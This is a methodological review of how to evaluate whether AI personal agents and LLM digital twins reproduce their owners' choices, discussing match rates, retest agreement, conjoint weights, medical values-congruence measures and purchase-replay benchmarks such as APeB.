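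*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other topics. GPT-4.1-mini then tried to predict each person's answers to 88 of the questions from their answers to the rest. Its predictions scored 71.7%, while random answers scored 59.2%. When people answered the 88 questions again some weeks later, their new answers scored 81.7% against their old ones.

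These percentages are higher than the share of exact matches would be, because Toubia and colleagues give partial credit on questions with more than two possible answers. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the error to the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for a person who answered 5 scores 83%, and a twin that always answered 4 would always score at least 50%.

Toubia and colleagues divide the twins' score by the retest score and report a ratio of about 88%, but random answers would get 72% by the same calculation. On a scale where random guessing is 0% and people's own consistency is 100%, the twins scored 56%.

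In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers later tested how much of the twins' success depended on personal data. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and luxury goods, and scored 164 outcomes with the same kind of partial credit. Twins with a person's full data scored 0.748, twins with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, the model without any personal data scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Adding hundreds of a person's answers to the demographic facts therefore raised the score by 0.2 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

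The full data did help the twins tell people apart. On a typical question, the correlation between twins' and people's answers was 0.20 with full data, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal data. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can rise without accuracy improving. In their example, two demographically similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that know only demographics answer 3 for both, and are off by one point each time. Twins with full data answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still off by one point each time. This improvement would help a market researcher who wants to know which people are likelier to buy something, but not an owner whose agent still orders the wrong item.

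The twins' answers were also too uniform, varying less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of the model with no personal data than to those of the people they represented.

In 2024, the first version of Park and colleagues' study reported more encouraging results. Agents built from two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people did themselves two weeks later. The current version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given only demographics, the model matched 60.4% of answers exactly, barely more than always choosing the most common answer did. It matched 69.4% when given an interview, and 72.8% when given both an interview and survey answers.

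| | Random | No personal data | Demographics | Full personal data | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toubia and colleagues (partial credit) | 59.2% | – | – | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues (partial credit) | 62.9% | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% | – |
| Park and colleagues (exact matches) | 35% | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |

Adding personal data to demographics raised scores by 12 points in one study and by almost nothing in the other. The scoring probably explains part of the difference, since partial credit already gives a middling answer a high score and leaves less room for improvement. Park and colleagues' participants had also answered other questions from the same survey, and in their interviews had stated the answer outright for about one question in ten, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro,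 without much improvement, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to Claude Opus 5.5.

Even Park and colleagues found no benefit from personal data when choices involved real money. Their participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Buying and bargaining have more in common with these games than with attitude surveys. The simulations missed people's choices by an average of 27% of the range when given demographics and 29% when given interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everybody missed by 28%, and people's own second attempts differed from their first by 21%. In the lottery experiment, by contrast, 13 earlier choices improved predictions of new ones. A plausible explanation is that past choices of the same kind help predict decisions about money, while a life story does not.

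Newer models do not seem to have made much difference on the original Twin-2K-500 questions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested six models, most of them open-weight, which scored between 67.8% and 72.0%. Correlations across people on individual questions were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers might give.

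The correlations were much higher when Zhang and Ma compared each person's whole set of answers with the twin's. But a twin can do well on that measure without any information about the person. If nearly everyone rates nuclear power as riskier than bicycles, a twin that does the same will produce a pattern of answers similar to almost anyone's.

One question is about a vaccine that has a 5% chance of killing the person who takes it but prevents a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of people refuse the vaccine. For the five models whose rates Zhang and Ma give, the twins refused it 0.2% to 9.4% of the time, so they could have matched at most about a fifth of the people who refused. A good average score would not reveal this, and *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that such scores do not establish how many questions could be put to a twin instead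 of a person.

### Agents that prefer what is popular

When an agent knows little about its owner, its errors tend to favour popular options. Matz and colleagues examined this in Facebook data as well as in their experiment with films, books and podcasts. They showed GPT-4o pairs of pages that a user already followed and asked which one the user should follow next. The user liked both pages, so neither answer was wrong, but 50 pairs were enough to show whether GPT-4o consistently favoured the more popular page. Across 1,000 users, GPT-4o without personal information chose pages that were 0.21 standard deviations more popular than random picks from the same pairs. The difference fell to 0.08 when it had the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts.

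In the experiment, agents without personal information again chose more popular items than people chose for themselves, by 2.2 standard deviations. But agents with a summary of the person's ChatGPT history chose less popular items than the person had, by 0.74 standard deviations. The claim that AI agents make people's choices less distinctive therefore holds for generic agents in both studies, but for personalised agents only in the Facebook data.

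An agent can pick obscure films without understanding its owner's taste. In the experiment, people with unusual selections were mostly no more likely than others to get unusual selections from their agents. Agents were better at matching unusual selections to the right people when they had seen the person's actual choices in the same category, such as other films, especially if they chose the whole collection at once. However, relying on these choices also made the agents' selections more popular and less varied.

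These results give another reason to compare agents with the common-choice baseline. An agent that favors bestsellers will match its owner whenever she wants one, so it may look competent for months before she wants something else.

### The owner's consistency as an upper limit

People often choose differently when they face the same options again. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) analyses an experiment in which people chose twice between the two lotteries in each of 91 pairs. On average, people reversed about 29% of their choices, although the majority's choice changed in only four pairs. When an agent sometimes fails to match a person's choices, the cause may therefore be her inconsistency rather than the agent's misunderstanding of her.

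Researchers often allow for people's inconsistency by dividing the match rate by retest agreement. This wrongly treats retest agreement as the highest match rate an agent can reach. Suppose an owner picks option A with probability *p* each time she faces a decision, and otherwise picks B. She picks the same option on two occasions with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agent that always picks the option she favours will match her with probability max(p, 1 − p).

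With *p* at 0.9, retest agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, but the agent matches her 90% of the time. The agent does better because its answer never varies, so they differ only when she departs from her usual choice. In a retest, she can depart from it on either occasion. Dividing by retest agreement would give an agent that scored 82% a result of 100%, even though it could still improve by eight points, and the best possible agent would get 110%.

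*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed by simulation that a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other. Two simulated people sorted items into two classes, with probabilities that depended on one feature of each item. A simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels and then classified 100 new items. Its average kappa with the two people was 0.35, while their kappa with each other was 0.16. Since both people followed the same rule, the result also applies to one person who answers twice. The model could lose its advantage if people's answers also depended on a second feature that it lacked. Personal agents will often lack such features, which may be why so few of them have reached retest agreement, let alone passed it.

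How far the division overstates success depends on how an owner's inconsistency is spread over her decisions. The lottery reversals imply a retest agreement of about 71%. If *p* were the same for every decision, it would be about 0.82, and an agent could match 82% of her choices. If she were instead certain about 42% of the decisions and tossed a coin for the rest, retest agreement would still be 71%, but no agent could match more than 71% of her choices, because the coin tosses are unpredictable. Asking each question only twice cannot distinguish these cases, so the limit could be anywhere between 71% and 82%. If the people in *Should I State or Should I Show?* were about as inconsistent, the agent that matched 74% of their choices may have been close to the limit or as much as eight points below it.

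More repetitions give a better estimate. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some pairs up to 20 times over two weeks. They shuffled the order of the patients and their details to make the repeats less noticeable. For each person, they recorded the share of times the person made their more frequent choice, which directly estimates max(p, 1 − p). This share averaged 86% to 88% in three cases designed to divide opinion, and at least 99% in three easy ones.

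In the least stable case that Boerstler and colleagues report, an agent could hope to match 86% of a person's answers. The average and spread they report imply that two answers from the same person would agree only about 79% of the time. Their measure, which is how often people gave their more frequent answer, slightly overstates the agent's limit because chance alone can make one answer more frequent. If a person tossed a coin for each of 20 answers, her more frequent answer would make up 59% of them on average, but no agent could match more than half of her tosses in the long run.

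The formulas assume that *p* is the same on both occasions and that the first answer doesn't influence the second. If an owner remembers her first answer and repeats it, retest agreement will be too high, and dividing by it can also make an agent look worse than it is. If her tastes have changed between the two occasions, retest agreement will underestimate how well an agent could have matched her the first time.

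The limit of max(p, 1 − p) also assumes that the agent cannot predict when the owner will depart from her usual choice. Suppose she takes a taxi when it rains, which is one day in ten, and the bus otherwise. Her choices look only 90% predictable, but an agent that checks the weather can match all of them. With more than two options, retest agreement becomes the sum of the squared probabilities, and the limit becomes the largest single probability. Neither formula applies to scores with partial credit, where the best prediction is the median of the owner's possible answers.

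### What to report with a match rate

A match rate is informative only alongside the owners' retest agreement and the baseline score from always guessing the most common answer, both measured on the same decisions. Park and colleagues' best result without extra training, 72.8%, is 92% of retest agreement. The baseline would reach 75% by that measure, so the simulations closed about two thirds of the gap between the baseline and retest agreement. Researchers should also report whose choices supplied the baseline, how many times people answered each question, and whether near misses earned credit.

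Results for each person are necessary because an average can hide owners whom the agent serves badly. In the phone-permission study, for example, written descriptions improved agreement on average but made it much worse for some users. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. But measuring agreement for one person requires many decisions. An agent that matches 80% of an owner's choices in the long run will usually score between 60% and 95% on a sample of 20. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) recommends confidence intervals for this kind of score and an analysis of where the disagreements fall.

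Disagreements between an agent and its owner matter most when the owner departs from the common choice. Suppose an owner settles 200 calendar clashes and makes the common choice in 170 of them. An agent that always makes the common choice matches her 85% of the time. Another agent matches 158 of the 170 common choices and 15 of the 30 unusual ones, or 86.5% overall. The totals are almost equal, but the first agent matches none of her unusual choices and the second matches half.

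Even these results need a retest, because the owner's 30 departures from the common choice may be random. If she would make the common choice with probability 0.85 in every clash, no agent could have predicted which clashes would be the exceptions. The researcher can give her the same 30 clashes again some weeks later. If she repeats the unusual choice in only four or five of them, the agent had little to learn from those cases. If she repeats it in 25, she has stable preferences that a better agent could have matched.

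## Comparing the agent's choice with preferences stated beforehand

Few owners would work through hundreds of test cases to find out how good their agent is. It takes less of an owner's time to state in advance what matters to her. Evaluators can then calculate which of the available options her preferences favour and check whether the agent chose it. They could use her answers to one questionnaire about hotels to score every hotel the agent books in a year, including those it picks from lists too long for her to read.

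The result measures how often the agent agrees with a formula based on the owner's stated preferences. It is not a match rate, because the owner never makes the choice herself. If the formula is accurate, it predicts her informed choice, since it covers every option the agent found. Market and medical researchers have used such formulas for decades, and their experience shows how far to trust the formulas.

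### Three hotels and three weights

Suppose an owner is going to a conference and cares about the price of her hotel, the walk to the venue and how quiet the room is. She gives these attributes weights of 40%, 35% and 25%. The researcher scores each hotel from 0 to 100 on each attribute. The price score rises from 0 at $220 a night to 100 at $120, and the walk score rises from 0 at 25 minutes to 100 at 5 minutes. The quiet score comes from guests' reviews. A hotel's total is the sum of its three scores, each multiplied by its weight.

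| Hotel | Price (score) | Walk (score) | Quiet | Total at 40/35/25 | Total at 44/35/21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $120 (100) | 21 min (20) | 50 | 59.5 | **61.5** |
| Near | $190 (30) | 5 min (100) | 40 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| Quiet | $170 (50) | 15 min (50) | 100 | **62.5** | 60.5 |

With the first set of weights, the quiet hotel scores higher, so an agent that booked the cheap one made a mistake. Moving four percentage points of weight from quiet to price puts the cheap hotel ahead and makes the same booking correct, but few people could say whether price makes up 40% or 44% of what they care about.

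A weight also means little without the range it refers to. Suppose the agent's search finds a fourth hotel at $320, and the researcher stretches the price scale to include it. A price of $170 now scores 75 instead of 50, and with the second set of weights the quiet hotel beats the cheap one by 71.5 to 61.5. The owner's taste hasn't changed, and she would never have booked the $320 room. Her 44% weight described how much the difference between $120 and $220 mattered to her, so the researcher has to keep that scale and let the $320 hotel score below zero.

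Even with accurate weights, people choose somewhat unpredictably. Conjoint models, which estimate such weights, usually allow for this with the exponential formula that Arcanjo and colleagues applied to commuters. Suppose a ten-point lead makes the owner about 2.7 times as likely to choose the better of two hotels. With the first set of weights, she would then book the quiet hotel 43% of the time, the cheap one 32% and the near one 25%. An agent that always booked the quiet hotel would always pick the highest-scoring option but match her own choice only 43% of the time. Recording how many points the agent's pick fell short of the best option is therefore useful, since a close second is nearly as good for her.

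The formula also omits anything that wasn't on the questionnaire. In Anthropic's trading experiment, for example, any weights inferred from the employee's taste in snowboards would have favoured the model he already owned.

### Inferring the weights from choices

In conjoint analysis, people judge whole products instead of giving percentages, and researchers work out the weights from their answers. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) describes it as a core method of marketing research since the 1970s. In the choice-based version, which health economists call a discrete choice experiment, people pick one of several products with different attributes. In the adaptive version, software adjusts later questions based on earlier answers. Someone who picks the quiet hotel over the cheap one shows that the quiet and the shorter walk are together worth at least $50 a night to her. After a dozen or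 so such choices, a statistical model can estimate the weights that make her answers most probable.

Researchers usually hold back some of the choices, estimate the weights from the rest, and calculate the hit rate, which is the share of held-back choices that the weights predict correctly. This is a small held-out experiment within the questionnaire, with the formula in the agent's place. *Barter Markets for Conjoint Analysis* includes two such checks for each of three product categories, one right after the questions and one two weeks later. The delayed check is more relevant to a personal agent, which may act on its owner's answers long after she gave them.

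A hit rate on imaginary choices may still be a poor guide to purchases. *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*, an earlier paper by the marketing scholar Min Ding and two colleagues, questions whether most conjoint studies uncover true preferences, because participants' answers have no consequences for them. A person can easily ignore the price of a product she won't have to pay for. Researchers can't solve this simply by giving people whatever their answers imply they want, because they can't stock every product that a questionnaire might describe.

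Ding (2007), in *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis*, found a way to give participants' answers real consequences with only one real version of the product. The researcher uses a participant's answers to infer how much that version is worth to her, then draws a price at random. If the inferred value is at least as high as the price, she buys the product at that price. Suppose it is worth $200 to her. If her answers imply $260, she may have to buy it for $240, and if they imply $150, she may miss the chance to buy it for $170. Truthful answers therefore form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect to gain by answering differently while everyone else is truthful. In Ding's test with iPod packages, the mechanism predicted purchases substantially better than a standard conjoint study did. The experiments in *Barter Markets for Conjoint Analysis* confirmed that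 real consequences generally improve predictions.

An agent that really spends its owner's money based on her answers gives her the same kind of incentive. If she claims not to care about price, she will get expensive hotels. But a researcher who tests agents on simulated shopping would need something like Ding's mechanism to make owners answer as carefully.

A language model can also predict choices without estimating any weights. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-4 predict patients' choices between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on the patient's health and out-of-pocket cost. For each of 50 patients, GPT-4 used the answers to 28 questions to predict the answers to 20 others. It got 70.5% right when the 28 questions were the same for every patient and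 69.9% when they were selected at random, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 was also more accurate when the two treatments differed more obviously. This may be because, as in the hotel example, a slight misjudgement of the person's priorities can reverse the prediction when the options are nearly equal.

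However, Cheng and colleagues used 50 synthetic patients, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. The experiment shows that GPT-4 can pick up a pattern from a few dozen choices, but real patients' choices may follow a pattern more or less closely, and nobody can measure retest agreement by asking a synthetic patient the same question again. Cheng and colleagues compare the accuracy to that of surrogates, which is a low standard if surrogates do no better than guessing the most common answer. GPT-4 is an old model, but a newer one may not do much better, since Claude Opus 4.5 did no better than a simple economic formula in the lottery experiment.

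The formula's hit rate limits how much we can learn from an agent's agreement with the formula. Suppose the formula correctly predicts 70% of an owner's choices between two options, and the agent agrees with the formula 90% of the time. The agent matches the owner 80% of the time if it departs from the formula only where the formula is wrong about her, and 60% of the time if it departs only where the formula is right. An agent that always followed the formula would match her 70% of the time, so the agent that agrees less often with the formula could be the better one. Finding out which is better requires comparing both agents' choices with her own.

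Replacing the owner with a language model would make this worse. *Your Reviews Replicate You* proposes "customer digital twins" that answer conjoint questions in place of people, to save recruitment costs. That may be good enough for designing a product, but as a test of a personal agent it would compare one language model with another. The two might agree because both tend to choose well-reviewed products, whatever the owner thinks of them.

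### Values-congruent choices in medicine

Patient decision aids are booklets, websites and other tools that explain the options for a treatment or screening test and help patients work out what matters to them. Researchers judge these aids partly by whether patients make values-congruent choices, meaning choices that fit their stated values. The calculation is the same as for an agent, except that the patient makes the choice.

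Simple matching is a common method. *Effectiveness of a decision aid for patients with depression*, a randomised trial, applies it to patients' scores for their attitudes to antidepressants and to psychotherapy, with 10 as the midpoint of each scale. A patient who would choose only medication counts as congruent if she scores above 10 for antidepressants and no higher than 10 for psychotherapy. The analysis leaves out patients who were not sure what they would choose. Under this rule, a patient who would choose only medication is congruent if she scores 11 for antidepressants and 10 for psychotherapy, but not if she scores 15 and 11, even though the second pair of scores shows a stronger preference for medication.

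The Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice (MMIC), widely used in screening research and described in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026), adds a test of knowledge. Patients answer eight questions about the screening test and rate their attitude to it on four seven-point scales. A patient makes an informed choice if she knows enough and her decision to have the test or not fits her attitude. Attitude totals range from 4 to 28, with a midpoint of 16, but researchers often divide positive from negative attitudes at the median of their sample, which might be 22. A well-informed patient who scores 20 and has the test has made an informed choice if the researcher uses the midpoint, but not if the researcher uses the median. If both studies use the median, she could also pass in one and fail in the other because the other patients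 in the second study were keener on the test.

Other researchers fit a regression model that predicts treatment from the values of all the patients in a study, then count a patient as congruent if she received the treatment the model predicts for her. In two of the reviews that Sprosen and colleagues examined, about half of the studies used simple matching, while 44% used regression in one review and 33% in the other. With regression, if doctors routinely ignore patients' worries about side effects, the model gives those worries no weight, and the patients whose worries were ignored count as congruent. This would be a serious problem for measuring agents, because a model fitted to an agent's own record would count its choices as congruent even if it routinely ignored some of its owner's preferences.

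Some researchers predict a patient's choice only from the attribute the patient ranks first. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* describes an experiment in which 282 people imagined choosing a treatment for lung cancer. Some completed an adaptive conjoint exercise, some ranked the attributes, and some did neither. People who did the conjoint exercise did not feel clearer about their values, but their choices fitted their values better. However, the researchers worked out the expected choice in the other two groups from the top-ranked attribute alone, and they devised this measure after collecting the data. The improvement may therefore come partly from the scoring. In the hotel example, this method would predict the cheap hotel because price is the owner's top attribute, even though her full weights of 40/35/25 favor the quiet one.

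These differences complicate the evidence on whether decision aids work. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), combines 209 trials with 107,698 participants. In the 21 trials that measured whether people made an informed choice that fitted their values, those who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely to do so as those in usual care (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). The review rates the certainty of this evidence as moderate.

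Exercises that focus on values seem to account for only a small part of this improvement. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) pooled 11 comparisons of such exercises with a control and found that the exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' values by 4 percentage points. The aids in the Cochrane review also gave people information, and raised their knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100. On a measure like the MMIC, a patient who always wanted the screening test can go from failing to passing just by learning more about it. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

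Witteman and colleagues also found more values-congruent choices with multicriteria decision analysis than with other exercises. In this method, as in the hotel formula, people rate how much each attribute matters, and a model calculates how well each option fits. But if patients see the model's result before they choose, some may follow it. Their choices would then fit their stated values even if their ratings were careless.

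Decision aids have improved scores for congruence between patients' choices and their stated values, but the Cochrane review found, with high certainty, no difference in regret between people who used the aids and people who did not. An agent's agreement with its owner's stated preferences is therefore weak evidence that the owner would endorse what it did.

*Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* found that only 13 of 86 trials measured congruence, six of them with the MMIC. *A systematic review of quantitative health preference methods to support value clarification* (van Til, Peay and Osman, 2026) examined the use of conjoint analysis and similar methods in decision aids. ISPOR, the professional society that sponsored the review, says in *Decision aids increasingly use quantitative preference activities to support patients clinical decisions* (2026) that the field still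 needs standard guidelines and studies that compare these methods with one another.

A doctor's recommendation is the closest medical parallel to an agent's choice, because someone other than the patient selects the option. *Outcomes associated with matching patients' treatment preferences to physicians' recommendations* describes a measure that compares each patient's preferences, established through conjoint analysis, with what the doctor recommended. A researcher could replace the doctor with an AI agent without changing the method.

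### Whether models respond to stated values

A researcher can test whether stating an owner's preferences makes any difference to an agent's choices before testing whether the agent follows them exactly. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this with two medical cases, a patient on chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort. Each case ended with either no stated preference or one of 12 statements from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each made a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

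When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1's averaged 3.0, and Claude's and Gemini's both averaged 2.0. So a patient who doesn't state her values may get more or less aggressive advice depending on which model her doctor uses.

The patient's statements moved the ratings by an average of 0.5 points for Gemini and 1.1 for DeepSeek, with the other two models in between, or 13% to 27% of the four-point maximum. (The paper also gives a range of 3% to 7%, which comes from dividing by the maximum twice.) Yet in every case with a stated preference, the model's answer indicated that it had taken the patient's values into account. An owner therefore can't rely on an agent's explanation that it considered her wishes.

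The measure understates the shifts, which Basu calls modest. A model that starts at 2 can fall by only one point, however strongly the patient prefers gentle treatment. The average also includes four statements that Basu did not expect to affect aggressiveness, such as a request to hear all the options. Statements about risk moved the ratings by 31% of the maximum, and those about quality or length of life by 28%.

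Eight of the statements implied a direction. DeepSeek's ratings moved in that direction for all eight, GPT's and Claude's for six, and Gemini's for five. The other ratings may still be correct, because a rating that stayed the same counted as a failure, and the same treatment is sometimes best for both cautious and bold patients. Basu's design cannot identify those cases, since a statement such as "I prefer the safest option" doesn't specify how much benefit the patient would give up for safety. Conjoint weights would provide that information.

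Basu also tried six changes to the prompt with GPT-5.2 on one case. Asking the model to list the patient's values before recommending anything slightly reduced its average shift. Asking it to score each treatment on several criteria, much as in the hotel table, raised the number of shifts in the right direction from four of the eight to five. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect. Basu ran each combination only once, and the models have since been superseded. The models also rated their own recommendations, so a rating could change without a meaningful change in the treatment, or stay the same when the treatment did change. Still, the method is inexpensive, needs no owner, and can show that an agent isn't following its owner's preferences if its choices stay the same whatever she says she wants.

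### Preferences that depend on the question

All these methods assume that people have weights before anyone asks, and that those weights govern what they choose. Psychologists and economists have long suspected that people partly construct their preferences while answering. If so, two reasonable questionnaires could produce different weights for the same owner, and the agent's score would depend on which one the researcher used.

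Witteman and colleagues list several relevant randomised trials. In one, Pignone and colleagues asked 104 adults about colon cancer screening. Some completed a discrete choice experiment, and others rated and ranked the attributes of the tests. The method affected which attribute people later called most important, but not which test they picked from unnamed descriptions or whether they intended to be screened. Brenner and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger trial on the same decision. In a trial with 604 men deciding about prostate screening, a discrete choice experiment made them slightly less likely to name the risk of dying as most important and more likely to pick the unnamed option that resembled the usual blood test. It did not change their intention to be screened.

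The trials support the idea of constructed preferences, but mostly for what people say is important to them. Their intentions were more stable. An agent that followed the stated priorities could therefore change its choice from one questionnaire to the next, even though its owner would have made the same choice each time. The email study by Lai and colleagues is consistent with this, since people's stated priorities were a poor guide to their choices.

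A less radical explanation is that the phrase "most important" is ambiguous. A person may call the risk of dying most important in general, then learn from a discrete choice experiment that the available tests differ only slightly in that risk but a lot in inconvenience. Her answer may then change because she is considering a different range, as with the $320 hotel, even though her preferences are the same. The trials don't show how much of the change comes from this and how much from people forming preferences on the spot.

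Conjoint models infer weights from answers about imaginary products, and those weights predict real purchases. The predictions improve when the answers have real consequences for the respondent. Both findings are also evidence against the view that questions create preferences from nothing. The weights reflect preferences that last beyond the questionnaire, though perhaps not accurately enough to decide between two hotels three points apart.

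To allow for this, an evaluation can measure each owner's preferences in two ways, such as direct ratings and a conjoint exercise, and score the agent only on decisions where both sets of weights favour the same option. The remaining decisions will be the easier ones, so the score will overstate how well the agent does. Reporting how many decisions were excluded would at least show how often the owner's stated preferences failed to settle the choice.

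Designers of decision aids accept that their questions may change people's preferences, because they want patients to work out what matters to them. A patient who has never thought about a treatment may have no settled preference until she does. The weights she gives afterwards may come close to what she would choose on reflection. But if an owner answers similar questions about hotels, an agent that follows her weights may not book the one she would have picked in five minutes on an ordinary evening without a questionnaire.

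## Replaying recorded purchases

An owner's order history records choices she made herself, with her own money, before she had an agent. To replay one of these purchases, a researcher holds it out, gives an agent her earlier history and the options she was choosing from, and checks whether the agent picks the item she bought. She doesn't have to answer any questions, and because no researcher was watching her shop, the study can't have made her more careful. The match rate is evidence of how often the agent picks what she would have chosen by herself, but it doesn't measure whether she was pleased with her purchases or whether they were good for her.

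### Shopping sessions with real alternatives

In *APeB*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 5,648 replays from the logs of a short-video and livestream platform where people can also buy products. Each replay covers one person's shopping session, from a search to a purchase at most 30 minutes later. The agent chooses from the products the shopper looked at during the session, 14.1 on average. At least nine of the products the shopper passed over belong to the same category as the one bought. The agent can also draw on up to 60 days of the shopper's earlier activity, which averages 187 records of products and videos, including 18 orders.

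Each agent worked from one of two searches the shopper had typed. The vague query is her earliest search related to the purchase, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day). The refined query is the last search before the purchase to name a kind of product, such as "oversized long-sleeve". The table shows how often the agent's top pick was the product she bought. UniSAR is a conventional recommender trained on search and purchase records.

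| | Vague query | Refined query |
|---|---|---|
| UniSAR, no history | 14.1% | 18.3% |
| UniSAR, with history | 25.9% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2, no history | 23.8% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5.2, with history | 25.6% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.2, with history and search tools | 26.2% | 43.3% |

Random guesses would be right about 7% of the time. Personal history raised GPT-5.2's match rate by only 1.8 percentage points with the vague query and 4 points with the refined one. Using the refined query instead of the vague one raised it by about 12 points. But the shopper usually wrote the refined query after looking at some of the products, and so had already done part of the work that an owner would want to delegate. An agent that gets its request at the start of shopping is in the same position as the one that scored 25.6% with the vague query.

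The small gain from history seems to come from knowing the particular shopper. Yang and colleagues also showed GPT-5.2 pairs of products, one that the shopper had bought and one they had passed over. It picked the purchase 71% of the time with the query alone, 68% with a stranger's history and 83% with the shopper's own. But more history didn't help two other models, which did slightly worse with 240 records than with 60.

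GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.2 on the full menus, scoring 25.4% with the vague query and 37.2% with the refined one. In 100 of the sessions, human judges identified the purchase 34% of the time with the vague query, somewhat better than GPT-5.2's 25%, and 40% of the time with the refined one, compared with GPT-5.2's 38%. The judges didn't know the shoppers, so their scores don't set an upper limit. The shoppers might do much better if they chose again from the same products, but a log can't be used to test that.

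The shoppers in APeB were among the platform's most active users, and every session ends in a purchase. The replays therefore can't test whether an agent would buy nothing when its owner would have closed the app, which is a serious gap for an agent with access to a bank card.

### How the alternatives determine the score

The 25.6% depends heavily on the other products on the menu. When Yang and colleagues kept the same shoppers, vague queries and purchases but replaced the other products each shopper had considered with random ones from the dataset, GPT-5.2 found the purchase 95.9% of the time. With random alternatives, an agent only needs to rule out products that are unlikely to match the query, such as vitamins when the shopper is looking for a campus outfit. To choose among a dozen tops that she looked at, it has to know what she likes.

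Random alternatives can also make one system look better than another when it isn't. GPT-5.2 beat UniSAR by almost 15 points on the random menus, but the two scored about the same on the real ones.

Recommender researchers have known about this problem for some time. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) warns that easily dismissed alternatives lead to severe overestimates of accuracy, and gives a formula for the effect. Suppose an agent ranks 100 of a catalogue's 10,000 products above the one its owner bought. If the researcher draws 13 random alternatives, the agent picks the purchase whenever the draw includes none of those 100. The probability of that is about (1 − 100/9,999)^13, so the agent scores about 88% even though it would never have picked the purchase from the full catalogue.

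A second agent might rank the purchase first in 40% of cases and 5,000th in the rest. On the full catalogue, it matches its owner 40% of the time, while the first agent never does. Against 13 random alternatives, the second agent still scores 40%, but the first scores 88%. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (Krichene, 2020) shows more generally that testing against random alternatives can reverse which of two recommenders looks better, even on average over many random draws.

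The products a shopper considered aren't the right menu for every purpose either. An agent searching a whole shop has to find a good shortlist and then choose from it. Random alternatives mostly test whether it can find good candidates, while considered products test whether it can choose among them. An agent that does both will probably match its owner less often than one given her shortlist, because the shortlist it finds may not include what she would have bought.

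The information in the prompt can affect the score as much as the menu does. In *Large Behavior Model*, Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026) trained a language model on about 160,000 retail transactions by 1,500 customers and tested it on other baskets from the same people. In the hardest version of the test, accuracy was near chance when the prompt contained no evidence linking the product to the customer's past purchases. It rose to about 60% when the prompt named similar items, and to 95.9% when one line stated the similarity. GPT-5.5 scored 73.4% with the same line. Modecrua and colleagues conclude that the model relies on evidence in the prompt and does not work out the similarity itself. The program that writes that line therefore does much of the predicting.

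### What counts as the same choice

The strictest replays require an agent to repeat its owner's behaviour click by click. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the type of action, the button or link clicked, and any words typed in the search box. DeepSeek-R1 predicted 11.86% of actions correctly. But an owner has little reason to care whether her agent browses as she does, since it could skip every review and still buy the product she would have chosen. In *OPeRA* (2025), a public dataset of recorded shopping sessions, about 21% of clicks were on reviews and only 6% were on purchase buttons.

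*Customer-R1* (2025) scores the same replays by several rules. Under the loosest rules, the agent only has to predict the type of action, or whether the session ended in a purchase or with the shopper leaving. This last rule fills part of the gap in APeB because the agent gets credit for recognising when its owner would buy nothing.

The choice of rule made a large difference in the Amazon experiment by Sun and colleagues. The agents chose the identical product in 1.3% of cases, but on whether to buy at all, they scored 0.9 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of the agents' purchases that the people also made with the share of the people's purchases that the agents also made. An agent that always bought would have scored 1, because every participant bought something.

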